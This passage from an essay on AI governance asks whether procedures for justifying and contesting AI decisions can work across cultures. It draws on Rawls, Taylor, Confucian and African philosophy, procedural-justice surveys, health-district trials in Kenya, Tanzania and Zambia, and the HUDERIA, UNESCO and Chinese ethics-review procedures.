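Critics such as the political theorist Charles Beitz object that Rawls gives peoples the moral standing that belongs to persons. If a scoring system excludes a Christian in Kazanistan from senior posts, she gains little from knowing that foreign governments respect her own government. Rawls's principle of tolerance also concerns how governments treat one another, so it does not oblige a foreign company to build the scoring system.

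The philosopher Charles Taylor offers a more hopeful account in his essay "Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights". He separates a norm from the legal form that enforces it and from the deeper beliefs that justify it. His main example is a reforming movement in Thai Buddhism. Its members supported human rights and democracy because they were committed to non-violence and believed that each person is responsible for their own enlightenment. They did not need the Western idea of individual autonomy. Taylor hopes that people who have agreed on a norm will later come to understand one another's reasons for it.

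This is the convergence view of public reason applied between societies, and it has the same weakness, which is that parties who accept a rule for different reasons may disagree about what it covers. Suppose two governments agree to ban AI systems that manipulate voters, one because it thinks citizens must choose freely and the other because it wants to preserve social harmony. They will agree that the ban covers a foreign power's fake accounts, but may well disagree about whether it covers an opposition party's persuasive chatbot.

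ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) apply similar ideas to AI in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They focus on how Europe and North America cooperate with East Asia, and argue that more of the mistrust between these regions comes from misunderstanding, and less from real disagreement about values, than people usually suppose. They recommend translating important documents and exchanging researchers. They also point out that when values do conflict, countries don't need common standards for every use of AI, and can sometimes agree on a practical matter while disagreeing about the principle.

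Their argument works best for problems that cross borders, such as accidents with powerful models, where each country gains if the others take care. It works less well for someone applying for a loan or a pension. Her government gains nothing abroad by giving her a right to appeal, and foreign governments have little reason to insist on one.

### Whether public reason needs free and equal citizens

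Someone from another tradition may object that using a procedure built on the idea of free and equal citizens means exporting liberalism while calling it neutral. Several philosophers have worked out how public justification might work from a different starting point.

Sungmoon Kim, a political theorist in Hong Kong, adapts public reason to East Asia in *Public Reason Confucianism* (2016). He argues that many East Asian citizens, including Christians and Buddhists, still share Confucian habits such as respect for parents and elders. In his view, a state may promote these values as long as it justifies its laws in terms that citizens can share and challenge. Rawls would not let a state rely on a particular view of the good life for its most important laws. Kim disagrees with Confucian thinkers who would give more power to the wise and virtuous, because he wants a constitutional democracy with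 equal citizens.

In the pension example, Kim's approach could allow an official to cite children's duty to their parents as a public reason. But the woman with the absent son could answer in the same terms, for instance by arguing that a rule that makes her beg from him shows no respect for parents. The approach has an obvious difficulty with a citizen who rejects Confucian values altogether, because her neighbours' Confucian habits are not a reason for her. Kim relies on constitutional rights to protect her, so his version changes the content of public reasons far more than it changes her standing to contest them.

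Ubuntu, a family of ideas from southern Africa, starts from relationships and is often summarized as "a person is a person through other people." In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi argues that AI has inherited a Western picture of the person as a separate, rational individual, and that this picture hides the harm AI does to communities. A bank that gives a loan applicant a sound reason for rejecting her and does nothing more may have met Binns's standard. Someone reasoning from Ubuntu could still object that the bank has cut her off from economic life and should help her find a way back in, perhaps by starting her on a smaller loan.

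The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu drew a theory of decision-making from a different African tradition. He described Ashanti councils that talked until they reached a consensus on what to do, even if some members still disagreed about what was right. He thought this fairer than majority rule, under which the same minority can lose every time. Wiredu asks for more than the 2021 proposal, under which a company can consult people and then overrule them.

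Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze, a Nigerian philosopher, replied that traditional rulers drew much of their authority from sacred beliefs rather than from winning arguments. People may also press a lone dissenter to give way for the sake of harmony. A company that holds this kind of meeting about its software should probably also let people object in private.

Decolonial critics care most about who writes the procedure and who gains from it. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Mohamed, Png and Isaac compare parts of the AI industry to colonial rule, in which powerful countries extracted resources from weaker ones and tested policies on them. They cite the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, which tested its methods in elections in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in the United States and Britain. They want people at the centre of the industry to learn from those at its edges as well as teach them.

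This criticism applies to the word "adapted" in the 2021 claim. If a board in London writes the steps and a partner in Nairobi may change only the examples, the Kenyans have little say over what the company counts as a harm or which questions it asks. A fairer test would be whether the Kenyans' changes to the procedure ever reach London. But a locally written procedure can still be unjust. Officials can dismiss their own citizens' complaints as foreign ideas, and a patient in a poor district may want the right of appeal that her government calls Western.

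### Whether people everywhere want a say

The philosophical dispute would matter less if people in all societies reacted to procedures in the same way. *Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, 2001) tested this with four studies of how people react to having a say in decisions. The studies compared the United States and Germany with China, Hong Kong and Mexico, where people more often accept large differences in power as natural, an attitude psychologists call "power distance".

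People generally responded worse when they had little say, for example by feeling less committed to an organisation. This effect was larger in the countries with low power distance. Where the researchers measured participants' own beliefs about hierarchy, those beliefs helped to explain the difference.

The finding concerns how strongly people react to losing a say. If this loss lowers commitment by two points on a scale in one country and by one point in another, people in both countries mind it. The studies dealt mostly with work and organisations, where an employee who dislikes the rules can sometimes leave. They are 25 years old, and none involved AI.

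Newer research on AI finds similar differences. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed Chinese, European American and African American respondents. The Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI than the European Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. African Americans resembled each of the other groups in some respects, which suggests that a country should not be treated as a single culture. The researchers called their evidence preliminary, and they asked people about an ideal AI rather than one that had made a decision against them, such as refusing a loan.

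A much larger survey, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57 percent were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. About 70 percent of respondents overall thought AI needed regulation. Higher trust might make people less interested in appeals, but it might also mean they expect someone to be checking the systems.

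None of these studies gave people in several countries the same adverse decision by an AI system and varied whether they received a reason or could appeal. An experiment that did would test the 2021 claim much more directly.

Even a clear result would not settle what people are owed. Someone who has never had a right of appeal may not miss it, and someone who has seen officials punish complaints may tell a researcher that she is content. Such evidence is a reasonable basis for choosing the form of a hearing, such as a public meeting or a private letter, but a much weaker basis for not holding one.

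### A trial in three African health districts

The best evidence on moving such a procedure between societies comes from health care. Two American scholars developed accountability for reasonableness, the framework that Wong adapted for algorithms, and its early trials were mostly in rich countries. In 2006 the EU-funded REACT project began introducing it in Malindi in Kenya, Mbarali in Tanzania and Kapiri Mposhi in Zambia. These are mainly rural districts with populations of 241,000 to 342,000.

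District health planners in such countries usually set priorities by estimating how much illness each disease causes and which treatments are most cost-effective. *Accountable priority setting for trust in health systems*, by the project's researchers, argues that these calculations cover only a narrow range of values and had not brought agreement or lasting improvement. *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems* (Byskov, Marchal and colleagues, 2014) reports what happened when the districts tried that approach instead.

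At the start, national policies in all three countries promised to involve communities, but none of the districts met the framework's conditions of relevant reasons, publicity, appeals and enforcement. The project set up a team in each district of three or four senior health managers and one or two researchers. The teams first held sessions to find out what local people thought of the framework, and found that it fitted well with values that health workers and community representatives already held. Each team then repeatedly described how its district made decisions, evaluated the process against the conditions, and tried to improve it. The project paid for meetings but gave the districts no other money.

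In some places the procedure made people more aware that fairness mattered, while in others it led more health workers and outside groups to take part in decisions. Byskov and colleagues conclude that the four conditions can work in practice and that people wanted something like them.

The evidence for that conclusion has some gaps. For the final evaluation, the researchers interviewed 54 people, including 24 who belonged to the health management teams or ran health programmes and 11 district or regional administrators. Others worked in hospitals, clinics and charities, and four sat on health boards. The list has no separate group for patients, so the interviews are better evidence of what managers thought had changed than of whether a patient could get a decision reversed. With only one district in each country, it is also hard to separate the effects of the framework from other changes.

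Maluka, Kamuzora and colleagues (2011), in *Implementing accountability for reasonableness framework at district level in Tanzania*, found that the framework helped to make planning in Mbarali district more transparent, accountable and fair, and to involve more people. Existing local committees made it easier to adopt, but the district had little freedom to act on its decisions, which hindered implementation.

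The health team's annual plan went to a health board, the district council and a regional office, and then to two departments of central government. After Parliament reviewed the budget, the district often received a drastically changed amount, sometimes late. It then needed permission from higher authorities to move money from one purpose to another. If villagers persuaded the health team that they needed a midwife more than new cupboards, the team might still be unable to hire one.

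Low public awareness and weak means of holding officials to account made the problem worse. Within the district, Shayo, Norheim and colleagues (2012) studied how gender, wealth, ethnicity and education could affect whose views counted in health decisions. Inviting everyone to a meeting does not help much if a poor woman expects the doctor to do the talking. Some scholars have therefore proposed a fifth condition, empowerment, which would require organisers to reduce such differences in power. Byskov and colleagues mention the proposal but note that the framework has not fully incorporated it.

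From November 2008, a full-time project worker in Mbarali district also coached the managers and recorded what they did. A government or company that copies the framework without paying for similar help may get less from it.

The trials support the claim that people in quite different places can recognise the same steps as fair. They also suggest that the main obstacle was that the people who listened to the reasons did not control the money, rather than African values or a foreign idea of reasonableness. An ethics board anywhere could have the same problem.

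### Three official procedures in 2026

Governments and international bodies now have repeatable procedures for AI. Three of these procedures use similar steps, such as describing the system, assessing its risks and reviewing it after release, but they give the public very different roles.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, developed HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four parts: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with the people affected, an assessment of impacts, and a plan to reduce them. Early on, a team considers "zero questions", including whether existing ways of solving the problem would be better than AI, and may decide to stop.

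HUDERIA is non-binding guidance. The organisation building or using the system does the assessment and decides whether and how to involve the people affected. The guidance suggests publishing the findings and setting up remedies, but only "where appropriate". When the Council published this edition, it had not finished its detailed materials on engagement, which it planned to adopt during 2026.

A person in Europe may still have other rights, such as CK's right to an explanation of her credit assessment. The Council's separate treaty on AI requires the states that join it to give people an effective way to complain about certain systems. HUDERIA leaves legal remedies to such laws.

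UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a long questionnaire, written mainly for officials who buy AI systems. Officials answer some parts themselves and can send others to the companies bidding for the contract, so a supplier may have to justify its product to win. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the completed form but does not require them to.

Officials completing the questionnaire must state whether people can appeal a decision, who handles complaints, how long this takes, and whether there is a procedure for investigating claims from the public, researchers or journalists. However, an official can truthfully answer "no" to all of these and still complete the form, and the government decides whether a bad answer stops the purchase.

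The assessment also contains a substantive limit. It includes questions about social scoring and mass surveillance because UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics states that nobody should use AI for either. All 193 member states, including China, adopted that recommendation. This seems to be the agreement on norms that Taylor hoped for, although a government can endorse the recommendation and still deny that its own cameras amount to mass surveillance.

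Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a summary written with help from AI, describes UNESCO's trials of the assessment in Latin America. The city of Bogotá used it on a chatbot for residents, five public bodies in Peru used it on systems in areas such as farming and energy regulation, and a company in Paraguay used it on an internal chatbot. The teams usually needed one or two half-day sessions. They found specific problems, including gaps between the assessment and Paraguay's own rules, and UNESCO is using their suggestions to revise the tool. This is the kind of learning Mohamed and colleagues asked for. However, the summary describes discussions among staff and does not mention residents taking part, and the published record does not show what the organisations changed afterwards.

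The Alan Turing Institute in London drafted the original proposal for the Council of Europe's HUDERIA, and UNESCO borrowed the institute's template for engaging the people affected. The steps have clearly spread, though mostly from one place.

China's procedure is much stricter. In April 2026 its industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial rules for AI ethics review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial translation. Universities, companies and other organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee or, if they can't, use an outside service centre. The project leader submits the project's purpose, data, algorithms and risk plan before work begins. The committee considers well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy, and normally decides within 30 days.

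If the committee rejects a project or asks for changes, it must give the applicant reasons or suggestions. The applicant can appeal to the same committee within three working days. The committee must normally review approved projects at least once a year, and it can suspend them. Three kinds of system need a second review by government-appointed experts: those that merge humans and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; those that can influence public opinion; and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. The second review may be unnecessary if another licensing process already covers ethics.

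These rules build on the general rules in the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. A committee needs at least seven members, including people from outside the organisation, and at least five must attend a meeting. Two-thirds of those present must approve a project, so at a meeting of five, four insiders can approve it over the objection of the only outsider.

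Anyone may report a violation to the organisation or the authorities, but people affected by the system have no right under these rules to see the committee's reasons or to appeal against an approval. Organisations send their annual reports to a government platform, and committee members must keep undisclosed information secret.

| Procedure | Legal force | Who gives reasons, and to whom | What the public can do |
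|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | Voluntary | The project team records its reasons, and may share them with the people affected | Take part if the team invites them; otherwise rely on national law |
| UNESCO's assessment | Voluntary, unless a government requires it | Suppliers and officials answer the questions; the government may publish the answers | Complain or appeal only if the organisation provides a way to do so |
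| China's ethics review | Binding on the organisations it covers | The applicant justifies the project to a committee; the committee explains refusals to the applicant | Report violations, but not appeal against an approval |

Other Chinese law gives individuals somewhat more recourse than the country's ethics review does. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects her, and can refuse a decision made by a machine alone. The government also invited public comments on a draft of the AI rules, but commenting on a rule is different from contesting a decision made under it.

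Different societies may also ask the same review question for different reasons. An introductory note in CSET's translation of the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the reviews as partly a way to prevent technology from undermining the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee in Shanghai and a team in Strasbourg could both ask whether a system manipulates public opinion, but the committee might be concerned that the system would help the government's critics, while the team might be concerned that it would silence them.

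It is too early to know how the Chinese rules work in practice. In May the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected regions. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) reports that the programme will produce more than five standards and a database of cases. The database could help committees treat similar projects alike, and if the ministry published it, outsiders could check whether they do.

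### A shared form without public contestation

China's rules meet the procedural part of the 2021 proposal better than the two voluntary methods, HUDERIA and UNESCO's questionnaire. Organisations in China have to follow set steps, keep records, and review a project after approving it, and someone can stop a project that fails. An organisation can use either voluntary method once, skip the difficult parts and ignore the result.

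But Morley and colleagues' proposal also requires a company to involve the people affected and to document its decisions in public. A Chinese company could do these things, but it can pass its ethics review without them. A European organisation can complete HUDERIA without consulting anyone outside. So none of the three procedures guarantees what the proposal requires. In practice, though, someone whom a European organisation ignores can turn to independent journalists, campaigners and courts more easily than someone whom a Chinese company ignores.

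A defender of China's approach could say that many people there trust official experts to protect them, and that demanding public contestation imposes a liberal preference. Research on power distance gives this argument some support, but the alternatives to liberalism do not support leaving people out. One can reject the liberal idea of the citizen and still think that a person who suffers under a decision deserves a hearing. Rawls's imaginary Kazanistan has to answer its dissenters, Kim's Confucian citizens can challenge the reasons their government gives, and Wiredu's councils keep talking to the minority.

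There is also a practical reason to hear from the people a project affects. A committee that hears only from applicants will learn a lot about the benefits of their projects and much less about the mistakes. In the Dutch benefits affair, the families knew they had not committed fraud long before the officials did. A society that values order and expertise has its own reasons to want that information.

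Many societies could accept a minimum under which a person can find out that a system has judged her, learn the reason, object without fear of punishment, and receive a reply from someone who did not make the decision and can change it. A court, an ombudsman or a council of elders could provide this, depending on whom people trust. Without this minimum, a shared procedure can still catch technical faults, as a safety inspection does, but it provides regularity without public reason.

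The existing procedures would need few changes to meet this minimum. China already registers its highest-risk projects on a national platform, so it could publish a summary of why each one passed and let the people affected appeal. Governments that adopt HUDERIA could make consultation and publication compulsory for high-risk systems. Those that use UNESCO's questionnaire could refuse to buy a system when the answer to "Can individuals appeal?" is no.
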